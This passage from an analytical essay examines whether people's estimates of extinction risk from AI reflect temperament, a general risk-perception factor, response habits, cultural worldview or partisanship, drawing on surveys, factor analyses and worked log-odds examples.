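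A cheaper option is to add the AI question to a panel whose members have already taken personality tests. The 4,030 Americans in the pandemic study by Angrisani and colleagues took theirs before ChatGPT existed, so few of them could have been anxious because of AI. Even if only half of them answered the AI question, the new study could detect an observed correlation as small as about 0.06.

The panel would reveal little about experts, but it is possible to survey enough of them too. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted. If they had also filled in a 20-item anxiety questionnaire, the survey could have detected a correlation as low as 0.08 between anxiety and their answers to that question. A study of people who have worked on AI for years would also need the rating by a relative or old friend suggested earlier.

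## Compare the person's estimates for unrelated hazards

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% may also give high figures for nuclear war, pandemics and house fires, or may be relaxed about everything except AI. Their estimates for other hazards would distinguish these two cases more reliably than an anxiety questionnaire, because anxiety predicts risk estimates only weakly.

Psychologists have found that people who rate one hazard high tend to rate unrelated hazards high too. They call the dimension behind this pattern a general risk factor, or sometimes risk sensitivity. It could measure the disposition term in the log-odds sum, but several things besides temperament can produce the same pattern.

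### How to find a general risk factor

Researchers first ask many people to rate many hazards. They then correlate every hazard with every other across those people, so that ten hazards give 45 correlations. If people who think a fire is likely also tend to think wars and floods are likely, most of the 45 will be positive. The last step is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved dimensions that would reproduce the correlations. With a single dimension, the model for each hazard is

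**rating = λ × F + u**

F is the person's score on the common factor. The loading, λ, is the strength of the link between the factor and this rating. The term u covers everything else, including noise and the person's beliefs about this particular hazard. If the ratings and F all have a standard deviation of 1, the loading equals the correlation between the rating and the factor. If the u terms are also unrelated to one another, two ratings have only F in common, so their correlation is the product of their loadings.

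Suppose every hazard has a loading of 0.6 on the factor. The ratings of any two hazards then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The factor also accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance in each rating, and the other 64% comes from the hazard itself and noise. The two figures match only because the loadings are equal. If two hazards had loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, their ratings would correlate at 0.32, but the factor would account for 64% of the variance in one and 16% in the other.

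A loading of 0.6 would greatly affect estimates of AI risk. If log-odds of AI extinction have a standard deviation of 2, people one standard deviation above average on the factor would have log-odds 1.2 higher than average, which is enough to turn 5% into nearly 15%. A correlation of 0.3 with anxiety would produce half that shift in log-odds.

Nobody can observe F directly, but the average of several ratings is a fair substitute because the parts specific to each hazard tend to cancel out. If each rating has a loading of 0.6 on F, a single rating correlates with F at 0.6, the average of three at 0.79, of five at 0.86 and of ten at 0.92. Using five hazards is much better than using one, but adding more after ten helps little.

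Psychologists also write about a general factor of risk preference, which Renato Frey and colleagues described in 2017. It concerns how willing people are to take risks, not how large they think the risks are, so a questionnaire about gambling or skydiving can't replace asking for their estimates of other hazards.

### Sjöberg's model of perceived risk

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's model combines general risk sensitivity with a person's attitude to the technology and a specific fear connected with it. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* describes the model for nuclear waste. General risk sensitivity is a person's average rating of several risks unrelated to radiation. The attitude is towards nuclear power, and the specific fear is of natural background radiation.

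Sjöberg reports that attitude, sensitivity and specific fear explain well over 30–40% of the variance in perceived risk. A later version of the model for nuclear waste, which added the severity of the consequences, explained about 65%.

Neither percentage is the share due to temperament. Someone who fears background radiation believes that radiation is dangerous, so they will probably consider nuclear waste dangerous too. Sjöberg rejects the objection that questions about such fears overlap in meaning with the perceived risk they are supposed to explain. Even if he is right, the totals do not show how much general sensitivity contributes by itself.

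The model also assumes that attitude comes before perceived risk. Sjöberg's statistical modelling supports that order, but people may equally come to dislike nuclear power because they have concluded that it is dangerous.

Risk sensitivity also differs from fearfulness. *Specifying factors in radiation risk perception* identified five kinds of fear from a questionnaire, and these were only rather weakly related to how risky people considered various hazards. So a person can rate nearly everything as risky without being fearful. Asking about control hazards, which are unrelated to AI and show how high a person's estimates run in general, may reveal a tendency that an anxiety scale misses, but high estimates for these hazards don't prove that the person has an anxious temperament.

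The tendency lowers some people's estimates and raises others'. Among Sjöberg's respondents on nuclear waste, extreme deniers of the risk outnumbered extreme alarmists by two to one. Checking a person's estimates for unrelated hazards is therefore as worthwhile when their P(doom) is very low as when it is very high.

An AI version of the model would measure sensitivity by the person's estimates for unrelated hazards, and attitude by a questionnaire like the one Stein and colleagues developed. To measure the specific fear, researchers could ask how uneasy the person feels about machines that nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe, such as driverless trains. Frey's *Psychological Drivers of Individual Differences in Risk Perception* (2021) compares general traits with judgments about one technology, 5G mobile networks, and a study of AI could follow the same plan.

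### Fourteen risks in Finland

In autumn 2020 a polling company asked 3,050 people in Finland how likely they were to experience each of 14 risks personally, on a scale from 1 ("unlikely") to 4 ("likely"). The list included fires, traffic accidents, violence, environmental disasters, a nuclear power disaster and war against Finland, but not AI. In *Measuring Subjective Risk Perception as a Latent Construct*, Saal and Puustinen found that a single factor fitted the answers well.

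All 14 loadings were positive, from 0.48 for workplace accidents to 0.72 for violence. War had a loading of 0.56, which implies that expecting violence and expecting war correlate at about 0.41, although the risk of being mugged has little to do with the risk of being invaded.

Saal and Puustinen report that the general factor accounts for 43.9% of the variance, but the average of their squared loadings is 40%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the first principal component, a weighted average of the ratings that also includes some of the variance specific to each hazard. With either figure, the general factor leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so people's answers also depend heavily on which risk they are asked about.

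A second factor improved the fit slightly. Hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war), social polarisation and failures of essential services had positive loadings on it, while fires, traffic accidents and workplace accidents had negative ones. The factor separates threats to society from everyday accidents fairly cleanly, so although Saal and Puustinen dismiss it as a statistical artefact, some people may well worry more about one group than the other. If so, the hazards compared with AI should include other threats to society, because a person who doesn't worry about house fires may still expect civilisation to collapse from one cause or another.

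They also tested whether the general factor came from a tendency to agree with everything, by looking for a second factor on which every risk loaded positively. They did not find one and concluded that this bias was not a major concern. The test is weak because a higher number meant more risk on all 14 questions, so a habit of choosing high numbers would have raised every answer and become part of the first factor. Detecting that habit would have required some questions on which a high number meant safety.

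People who had encountered a fire, or were close to someone who had, scored slightly higher on the general factor, with a correlation of only 0.12. Emergency workers scored about 0.45 points higher than others on a scale roughly five points wide, after controls for age, gender and employment. Their higher scores may be partly accurate, because a firefighter is more likely than a librarian to be hurt at work. Experience, employment and demographic characteristics together explained only about 5% of the variance. Temperament could explain much of the rest, but this result does not show that it does.

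The survey also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected how people thought about risk in general.

### Probability, severity and feeling

Many studies of perceived risk ask how "risky" or "serious" something is. In *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019) tested a multidimensional measure on hazards including health behaviours, pollution and extreme weather. They found that perceived risk largely reflected how people felt about the hazard. They suggest that a single general measure may capture how severe people think the consequences would be and how they feel about those consequences, but probably not how likely they think the outcome is.

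A general factor in ratings of seriousness might therefore reflect feelings shared across hazards, even if the same people's probabilities for those hazards had much less in common. The Finnish answers are some reassurance, because they were about probability and still had a strong common factor. But a four-point scale cannot distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, and much of the disagreement about AI is within that range. Anyone interpreting a stated P(doom) should therefore ask for numerical probabilities for the other hazards too.

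### Alarm about AI and about road hazards

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) is the largest study to compare people's views of AI with their views of unrelated hazards. It uses answers from 5,255 US adults to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Six questions covered concern about particular problems with AI: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. Three more covered excitement about AI, trust in it and its regulation.

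They sorted people by latent class analysis, a method that looks for groups whose members answer in similar ways. It produced four classes:

- **AI Ambivalent** (10.6%): the least concerned, and the most likely to trust AI and be excited about it.
- **Moderate Skeptics** (17.5%): mostly "somewhat concerned" about all six problems.
- **Concerned Pragmatists** (42.8%): mostly "very concerned" about all six.
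- **Extreme Alarm** (29.1%): overwhelmingly "extremely concerned" about all six.

Rafe and colleagues then compared the classes' answers to nine driving questions, which they had not used to form the classes. In the first six rows of the table, a lower number means people considered the hazard a more serious problem in their community.

| Average answer | AI Ambivalent | Moderate Skeptics | Concerned Pragmatists | Extreme Alarm |
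|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding (1–3) | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Aggressive driving (1–3) | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| Drunk driving (1–3) | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Driving after using marijuana (1–3) | 1.90 | 1.87 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Drivers distracted by phones (1–3) | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Risk to cyclists and pedestrians (1–3) | 1.79 | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.54 |
| Driving is becoming less safe (1–6, higher = less safe) | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.78 | 3.99 |
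| Experience of road rage (1–5, higher = more often) | 2.91 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 3.22 |
| AI or humans drive better (1–4, higher = humans) | 2.32 | 2.64 | 2.47 | 2.42 |

The class most alarmed about AI considered all six road hazards more serious than any other class did. The differences between classes were statistically significant for all nine questions. (The paper's list of variables gives the three-point scale in the opposite order, which would reverse the finding. But Americans would then consider drivers distracted by phones almost no problem at all, so the order in the table is much more plausible.)

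The pattern is less regular than Rafe and colleagues suggest when they call it monotonic. Moderate Skeptics were more concerned about AI than the AI Ambivalent but less bothered by aggressive driving. On speeding and phones, the Extreme Alarm class barely differed from the Concerned Pragmatists. Most of the difference is between the two more concerned classes and the two less concerned ones.

The gaps between classes are also small. The classes differed most clearly in their answers about phones, but if those answers have a standard deviation of about 0.5, class membership explains only about 4% of their variance. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, well below the 0.36 in the worked example. The underlying correlation may be higher, because sorting people into four classes and offering them only three answers would both weaken the measured correlation.

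The exception is the question of whether AI or humans drive better. Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers more than any other class did, including the two that were more worried about AI. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust and describe Moderate Skeptics as having the second-highest distrust of AI. Their own figures do not support this, since 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm class.

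A general risk factor offers a simpler explanation. Someone who sees danger everywhere will think poorly of both AI and human drivers. When people are asked which is better, these low opinions partly cancel, and alarm no longer predicts the answer.

That explanation works just as well if people in the Extreme Alarm class simply tend to choose the strongest answer available. The three more concerned classes differ mainly in whether they chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" for every problem, so the analysis may partly have sorted people by which answer they tend to choose. The six questions that shared the scale also had associations with one another of 0.33 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect association, but their associations with the three questions in other formats were only 0.09 to 0.27. A person who ticks "extremely concerned" about AI out of habit will probably also tick "major problem"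 for speeding.

Rafe and colleagues prefer a third interpretation, that cultural worldviews shape how people see both kinds of danger, but the study did not measure worldview or temperament. None of the six concerns was about catastrophe. The study makes it more likely that a general tendency affects P(doom), but does not show how large the effect is.

### AI, nuclear and biological risk in the XPT

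The XPT asked participants for the probability of catastrophe from several causes. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its announcement of the results that predictions about risk were highly correlated across topics. Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also tended to give higher probabilities for biological and nuclear risks.

The announcement gives no coefficients, and "highly correlated" could describe a wide range of them. If two hazards loaded equally on the general factor, a correlation of 0.36 would imply loadings of 0.6, with the factor explaining 36% of the variance in each estimate. A correlation of 0.64 would imply loadings of 0.8 and 64% of the variance. The correlation also depends on whether the institute used percentages, log-odds or ranks, because a few people who say 50% to everything can dominate a correlation between percentages. So the XPT is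 evidence of a general factor among serious forecasters, but it can't be used to estimate a loading for AI.

The institute reported that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI, measured in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. According to figures quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement, the median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074% among superforecasters and 0.55% among experts on the subject. But on the log-odds scale that gap is 2.0, almost the same as the 2.1 for AI extinction.

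The cause of the difference between the two groups is therefore probably not specific to AI, but it need not be temperament. The AI experts and the nuclear experts were different people, and each field may attract people who already fear its subject. Superforecasters are also more comfortable with very small probabilities, which would lower their estimates for every kind of extinction.

Another commenter suggested that people high in neuroticism start from a strong general assumption that the world is dangerous, and people low in it from a strong assumption that it is not. If so, people who are worried about AI should score higher on neuroticism than the sceptics. This might also explain why the most and least concerned forecasters largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed about extinction, since general assumptions have more influence where evidence is lacking. The commenter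 proposed giving the participants a personality test, which would be the most direct way to test this.

If the strongest proponents of AI risk wrote down large numbers out of habit, their forecasts for 2030 should be inflated as well as those for 2100. Karger and colleagues found that they were extreme only over the long range, which counts against that explanation. However, the participants who were best at predicting one another's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every source of disaster, not only AI. The general factor among the participants may therefore partly reflect differences in how much attention people pay to what others think.

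### What else could link the estimates

**Response habits.** Suppose people's beliefs about ten hazards are unrelated, but a tendency to give high or low numbers accounts for 20% of the variance in every answer. The estimates for all ten hazards will correlate at 0.20, and a factor analysis will find a general factor. The effect can be much larger for rare events. Someone who never answers below 1% and someone who is willing to answer 0.001% will differ by 6.9 in log-odds on every hazard that both consider extremely unlikely.

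Questions about harmless events can show whether someone overstates every small probability. Such a person should also overstate the chance that a random newborn is an identical twin. It also helps to ask about the absence of a disaster, such as the probability that nobody will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. Someone who sees danger everywhere will give a low answer, while someone who likes high numbers will give a high one.

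Some hazards are connected, since advanced AI could help someone design a pathogen or make a nuclear war more likely. Two people might agree that an engineered pandemic has a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity if powerful AI arrives this century, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. One is certain that powerful AI will arrive and says 4%. The other thinks there is a 20% chance it will arrive and says 1.6%. Their pandemic estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 only because they disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive, and their temperaments may be identical.

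A high estimate for one hazard can also lower a person's estimates for others. Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction from AI above 95%, so if he is consistent, he must put the combined chance of extinction from all other causes below 5%. He could seem calm about asteroids only because he expects AI to cause extinction first. Asking people to assume that nobody builds powerful AI deals with both problems, though some will find it hard to set AI aside.

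**Beliefs about institutions and human resilience.** A person who thinks governments are incompetent has a reason to expect trouble from nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI alike. So does anyone who thinks that civilisation is fragile and that a small band of survivors could never rebuild it. People can reach these beliefs, right or wrong, from evidence, so counting them as temperament would be a mistake. Including some natural disasters helps to separate distrust of institutions from temperament, since no government can cause or prevent a supervolcanic eruption. If someone's estimates are high for hazards that governments are supposed to manage and ordinary for the others, distrust of institutions is a better explanation than a gloomy disposition. The separation is imperfect because predictions of how many people would die in an eruption still depend on views about emergency planning.

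**Differences in exposure.** The Finnish survey asked people about risks in their own lives, and some people face more danger than others. Asking about a randomly chosen adult in the same country removes most of this problem. It may also remove some of the effect of anxiety, which was much clearer for risks to oneself in the Oxford study of students before exams.

When a person answers every question in one sitting, a bad mood can raise all of their estimates, and a first answer of 10% can become an anchor for the next nine. Randomizing the order prevents the same hazard from always setting the anchor. Repeating the questions on another day shows how much of the common element in the estimates lasts.

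### Which hazards to ask about

No single hazard avoids all of these problems, so the set should be mixed.

| Question | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Chance that a randomly chosen adult in the country will die in a road accident within ten years | An everyday danger with good statistics and no difference in personal exposure |
| Chance that a randomly chosen person will eventually die from a bee or wasp sting | A rare danger with a known answer |
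| Chance that a random newborn is an identical twin | A rare but harmless event, to detect trouble with small probabilities |
| Chance that an asteroid or volcanic eruption kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | A global disaster that neither AI nor governments are likely to cause |
| Chance that a natural pandemic does so, assuming nobody builds powerful AI | A global disaster that depends partly on institutions |
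| Chance that nuclear war does so, on the same assumption | A global disaster that depends heavily on institutions |
| Chance that nobody uses a nuclear weapon in war before 2050 | A reversed question, to detect a preference for high numbers |

The average should include only the dangers, since the newborn and the reversed question are checks on it. Saal and Puustinen calculated that a simple total of seven of their 14 risks would correlate at about 0.9 with the full factor score. This suggests a short list can work, but their seven leave out war and nuclear accidents and may not be the best ones for a comparison with AI.

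Stings have almost nothing in common with AI, so a correlation between estimates for the two would be hard to explain by real connections between the hazards or by distrust of governments. But stings are so mundane that temperament may hardly affect estimates for them, as with the chance of meeting a spider in Hengen and Alpers' survey. If a person's estimates are ordinary for stings and road deaths but high for every global disaster, an average of them all will hide that difference, so it is better to look at the two kinds of hazard separately.

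Probability estimates mean little without a comparison group that answered the same questions. For a single person, published medians can serve as a rough substitute. The next table compares four invented people with the XPT's superforecasters, whose median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war.

| Person | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction | Difference from the median for AI, in log-odds | Difference from the median for nuclear war, in log-odds |
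|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| B | 5% | 0.07% | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.01% | 0.002% | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| D | 0.01% | 0.07% | −3.6 | −0.1 |

A and B give the same P(doom), but B's high figure is specific to AI, so an explanation should start with B's beliefs about the technology. A is equally far above the superforecasters on both hazards, which may reflect a general tendency to give high figures, distrust of governments, or discomfort with small numbers. C's low figure for AI may likewise owe as much to a habit of giving low figures as to any argument about AI, while D's scepticism is specific to AI. One comparison hazard is too few to settle any of these cases. Subtracting a general tendency from A's or C's figure would also require an estimate of how strongly that tendency affects answers about AI, which nobody has published.

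## Test cultural worldview as a rival explanation

Some people who expect AI to end badly are also alarmed by nuclear power and handguns but relaxed about crime. Temperament explains this mixture poorly, because an anxious disposition should raise all of a person's estimates. Cultural theory offers another explanation. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people take a danger seriously when it reflects badly on social arrangements they already dislike. For example, people who resent the power of large companies are quicker to believe that industry is poisoning rivers than people who value free enterprise, who dislike the usual remedy, regulation.

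The theory applies to low P(doom) figures as well as high ones. If AI might kill everyone, governments have a strong case for controlling the companies that build it. People who distrust those companies may therefore find the risk easier to believe in, and people who distrust governments may find it harder.

### The worldview scales

Douglas described ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people's lives depend on the groups they belong to, and "grid" is how far rank and rules decide what each person may do. Hierarchies have strong groups and strong rules, while egalitarian communities have strong groups and few rules. Individualists live with weak groups and weak rules, and fatalists live under strong rules without a group to protect them.

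Karl Dake, who worked with Wildavsky, wrote a questionnaire with a separate scale for each outlook. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues later used two continuous scales instead:

- **Hierarchy–egalitarianism:** whether, for example, the country has gone too far in pursuing equal rights.
- **Individualism–communitarianism:** whether, for example, the government interferes too much in people's everyday lives.

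Kahan calls his version of the theory cultural cognition. He argues that people protect their standing among those who share their values by adopting that group's factual beliefs. In a 2011 experiment, his team showed Americans fictional scientists' credentials and positions on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Participants were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position suited their worldview. If the same happens with AI, worldview could influence whether someone defers to Hinton or to LeCun, and so affect how they judge the evidence.

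### The crossing pattern

If temperament explains a person's estimates, they will all be high or all be low. If worldview explains them, some will be high and others low, and someone with the opposite worldview will show the reverse. The table shows two more invented people, E and F. Each number is the difference in log-odds between that person's estimate and the average of a comparison group.

| Danger | E | F |
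|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Nuclear power | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Private gun ownership | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Crime | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| AI | +1.0 | +1.0 |

E and F give equally high figures for AI. E's figures are above average for every danger, by roughly the same amount. F's are high for the three dangers that egalitarians tend to stress and low for the one that hierarchical people do.

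A simple average of the first four dangers would nearly hide the difference (1.05 for E and 0.78 for F), because three of the four lean the same way. It is better to average each side separately. If L is the average for dangers that egalitarians stress and R is the average for dangers that hierarchical people stress, then

**general level = (L + R) / 2**

**cultural tilt = (L − R) / 2**

E has a general level of 1.03 and a tilt of 0.03, while F has a general level of 0.15 and a tilt of 1.25. A general tendency to give high estimates could explain E's figure for AI but not F's. Worldview could explain F's if AI has become one of the dangers that egalitarians stress. A person with all of F's signs reversed would worry about crime and dismiss climate change, nuclear power, guns and AI, and that person's low P(doom) would need the same check.

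A real test needs more than one question about crime. It could also ask about other dangers that hierarchical or individualist people might stress, such as illegal drugs and the damage that high taxes do to an economy. The questions also have to be specific. Kahan and his colleague Donald Braman pointed out that some people fear guns because of accidents and shootings, while others fear that without guns they could not defend themselves. Answers to "How dangerous are guns?" could reflect either fear, so it is better to ask for the chance that a randomly chosen adult will be shot within ten years.

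The pattern can be mixed, because an anxious egalitarian would have both a high general level of worry and a tilt toward particular risks. It can also be misleading. An engineer, for example, might be relaxed about nuclear power because of what they know about reactors rather than because of their worldview.

### Evidence from other hazards

Around 1990, Wildavsky and Dake analysed surveys of people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Egalitarians gave high ratings to dangers from technology and the environment but worried less than hierarchical people about social deviance. Cultural worldview predicted risk perceptions better than measures of knowledge or personality did, and at least as well as political orientation.

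Kahan's team found a similar pattern in a 2007 survey of about 1,800 Americans, designed mainly to explain why white men rate many hazards low. Hierarchical and individualist people rated the risks of environmental dangers and guns low, but hierarchical people rated the health risks of abortion high. A generally calm temperament would not produce that combination.

In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, the split between the two cultural camps over climate change was wider among people who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy, so poor numeracy does not explain it either. Kahan thinks people who are good with evidence are also good at finding support for what their group believes.

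Sjöberg considered these effects small. He found that the cultural theory scales explained only 5 to 10% of the variance in perceived risk. A 2014 meta-analysis by Wen Xue and colleagues found slightly more support for the theory. Egalitarians saw more environmental risk, and individualists and hierarchical people saw less, but the average correlations were small to moderate.

Supporters of the theory reply that the early scales were poor. Dake's were short and unreliable, and because they were separate, a person could agree with both the hierarchical and the egalitarian statements. If the worldview scale had a reliability of 0.5 and the hazard ratings 0.8, the attenuation formula would raise Sjöberg's 5 to 10% to 12.5 to 25% with perfect measurement. Better scales might find this, but the calculation does not show that they would.

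Sjöberg's criticism that worldview has only small effects also applies to temperament. Worldview explains 5 to 10% of the variance, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32. Anxiety's correlations with estimates of everyday misfortunes are about the same size.

Cultural worldview explains the general risk factor less well than temperament does, because a worldview should raise concern about some hazards and lower it about others, so its effects should partly cancel. It explains the road-hazard results in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* especially poorly, since speeding and drunk driving don't obviously divide people by worldview.

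### People who already expect the end of the world

A more specific kind of worldview may also affect estimates of AI risk. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Matthew Billet and colleagues (2026) studied people's beliefs about how the world will end. They first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in the US and Canada, and developed a 25-item questionnaire. In mid-2025 they gave it to 1,409 American adults from six groups: Catholics, Mainline Protestants, Evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. They had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

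The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives AI and disinformation as the examples of technological risk. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm from it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of US GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

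The table combines the results from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Dimension | What a high score means | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | The end will come soon | Higher perceived risk; more support for extreme action |
| Anthropogenic causality | Humans will cause it | Higher perceived risk; more support for extreme action |
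| Theogenic causality | A divine or supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | The person can influence what happens | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
| Emotional valence | The end will ultimately be good | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

The last result puzzled the researchers because someone who welcomes the end of the world has little reason to prevent it. The result remained after they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

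StudyFinds reports that these beliefs together explained about 15% of the variance in perceived severity and 16% in tolerance, which put them among the strongest predictors on a list that included political orientation and cultural worldview. Part of the 15% is unsurprising, because anyone who thinks humans will soon destroy the world will probably regard nuclear war as a severe risk. But Petrova reports that the beliefs still predicted people's responses after controlling for neuroticism and conservatism, so they are not just another measure of anxiety.

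Nearly a third of the participants agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. This does not mean that a third of Americans have a P(doom) above 50%, because people mean different things by the end of the world. Billet told DW that some mean human extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilisation, the destruction of the Earth, or a transformation that may lead to a utopia. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to expect a divine cause and to see the end as good. Such a believer could be certain that the world will end soon and still give a very low probability of extinction from AI, because they expect God to act first. Nonreligious participants thought the end was further away, but were about as likely as others to say that humans could cause it.

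Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs, except among Evangelicals and Muslims. They may have scored higher on perceived closeness partly because "within my lifetime" covers more years for them, perhaps 60 for a 25-year-old compared with 15 for a 70-year-old.

The evidence on AI is indirect. The abstract lists technological risk among the five kinds that end-of-world beliefs predict, but neither the abstract nor the press reports give a separate result for it. Only about 280 people would have been assigned to that category, and some of them may have been thinking about disinformation rather than AI.

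The study complicates the test for temperament. If people who think the end is close rate every global risk as severe, as Billet suggests, their estimates will all be high, just as an anxious person's would be. Billet and colleagues could not check this within individuals because each participant rated only one kind of risk. Someone with uniformly high estimates should therefore be asked whether they expect the world to end in their lifetime and what they think will cause it. Looking separately at everyday dangers and global disasters would also help.

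### Whether AI has acquired a political side

Opinions about a new technology may not follow cultural worldview at first. In 2009 Kahan's team studied views of nanotechnology, which most Americans then knew little about. Participants given no information about it did not divide by worldview. Among those who read a balanced account of its risks and benefits, individualist and hierarchical people became more favourable, while egalitarian and communitarian people became less so.

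Something similar may be happening with AI, though the surveys mostly record party or ideology, which only roughly indicate a person's position on Kahan's scales. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that in 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It has hardly changed among moderates in either party.

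The parties' average temperaments cannot plausibly have reversed in five years, and people's views on equality and government don't usually change that fast either. More likely, AI came to be associated with one side. Axios (2026) notes that the parties' opinions of AI companies diverged after the White House switched parties. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in OpenAI's reputation score grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026. Many people may simply be following their party's leaders.

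Cultural theory's flexibility is a weakness, because it could explain the Republicans' greater concern in 2021 (AI threatens the established order) as easily as the Democrats' greater concern now (AI enriches billionaires). A researcher who wants to test the theory on AI should say in advance which worldview will be associated with higher stated probabilities of catastrophe.

The size of the political gap depends heavily on the question. The next table includes two YouGov surveys, from *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). It also includes a Politico poll that divided people by their 2024 vote, described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), an AP-NORC poll from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and a survey by the University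 of Wisconsin–Madison (2026).

| Answer | Democrats, liberals or left | Republicans, conservatives or right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | YouGov |
| At least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 43% | 34% | Blaze Media |
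| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | Blaze Media |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |

The last row is weak evidence about polarisation, because there is little room for a gap when about 85% of both parties agree with a statement. The identical 17% figures are more striking, since politics does not seem to affect whether people say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

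If the two groups are equally large, the 17-point gap in concern about AI ending humanity corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, and the 9-point gap in the Politico poll to about 0.09. Politics would then explain 1 to 3% of the variance in these answers. Earlier evidence suggested a correlation of 0 to 0.2 between anxiety and estimates of shared dangers, so neither politics nor anxiety looks clearly more influential. These surveys did not collect probabilities, so the effect of politics on P(doom) could be larger or smaller.

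Americans are still much less divided about AI than about most political issues. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adults, conducted in February and March. The party gap on whether government has done too little to regulate AI was close to zero, compared with 65 to 76 points on most other issues. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that opinions did not closely follow age or partisanship. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on controlling AI.

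Opinion on AI has therefore begun to divide along partisan lines, but the date of an estimate matters. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, so a member of the public who gave a high P(doom) that year was probably not expressing party loyalty. Someone who gives a high or very low P(doom) in 2026 might be.

### What experts say they disagree about

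We can learn little from public polls about the people who give the best-known estimates. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and identified the premises behind each. Guests on opposite sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Values mattered more in arguments about AI and human relationships.

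This does little to count against worldview as an explanation, because cultural cognition predicts much the same result. Kahan claims that values influence what people believe about facts, so people with different values would still sincerely argue about forecasts and causes. Koçak and colleagues themselves warn that the reasons someone gives for an opinion may not be what produced it. The podcast study does rule out a simpler possibility, that pessimists and optimists agree on what will happen and differ only in how bad they think it would be. To test the cultural explanation, researchers would have to give the guests the worldview scales and the questions about climate change, nuclear power, guns and crime.

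### Overlap between worldview and temperament

Temperament and worldview are partly related. In a large American survey that Alan Gerber and colleagues published in 2010, emotionally stable people were somewhat more conservative, especially on economic policy. If neurotic people lean towards egalitarian views, and egalitarians now worry more about AI, a study could find a link between neuroticism and P(doom) that comes from politics. But the psychologist John Duckitt has found that people who see the world as a dangerous place tend to hold more authoritarian and socially conservative views. Because these two tendencies run in opposite political directions, a single left–right scale may hide them both, and Kahan's two axes would hide them less.

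A moderate overlap between temperament and worldview would not change the results much. Suppose that anxiety correlates at 0.15 with both egalitarianism and the log-odds of AI extinction, and that egalitarianism correlates at 0.25 with those log-odds. Controlling for egalitarianism would reduce the standardised effect of anxiety from 0.15 to about 0.12.

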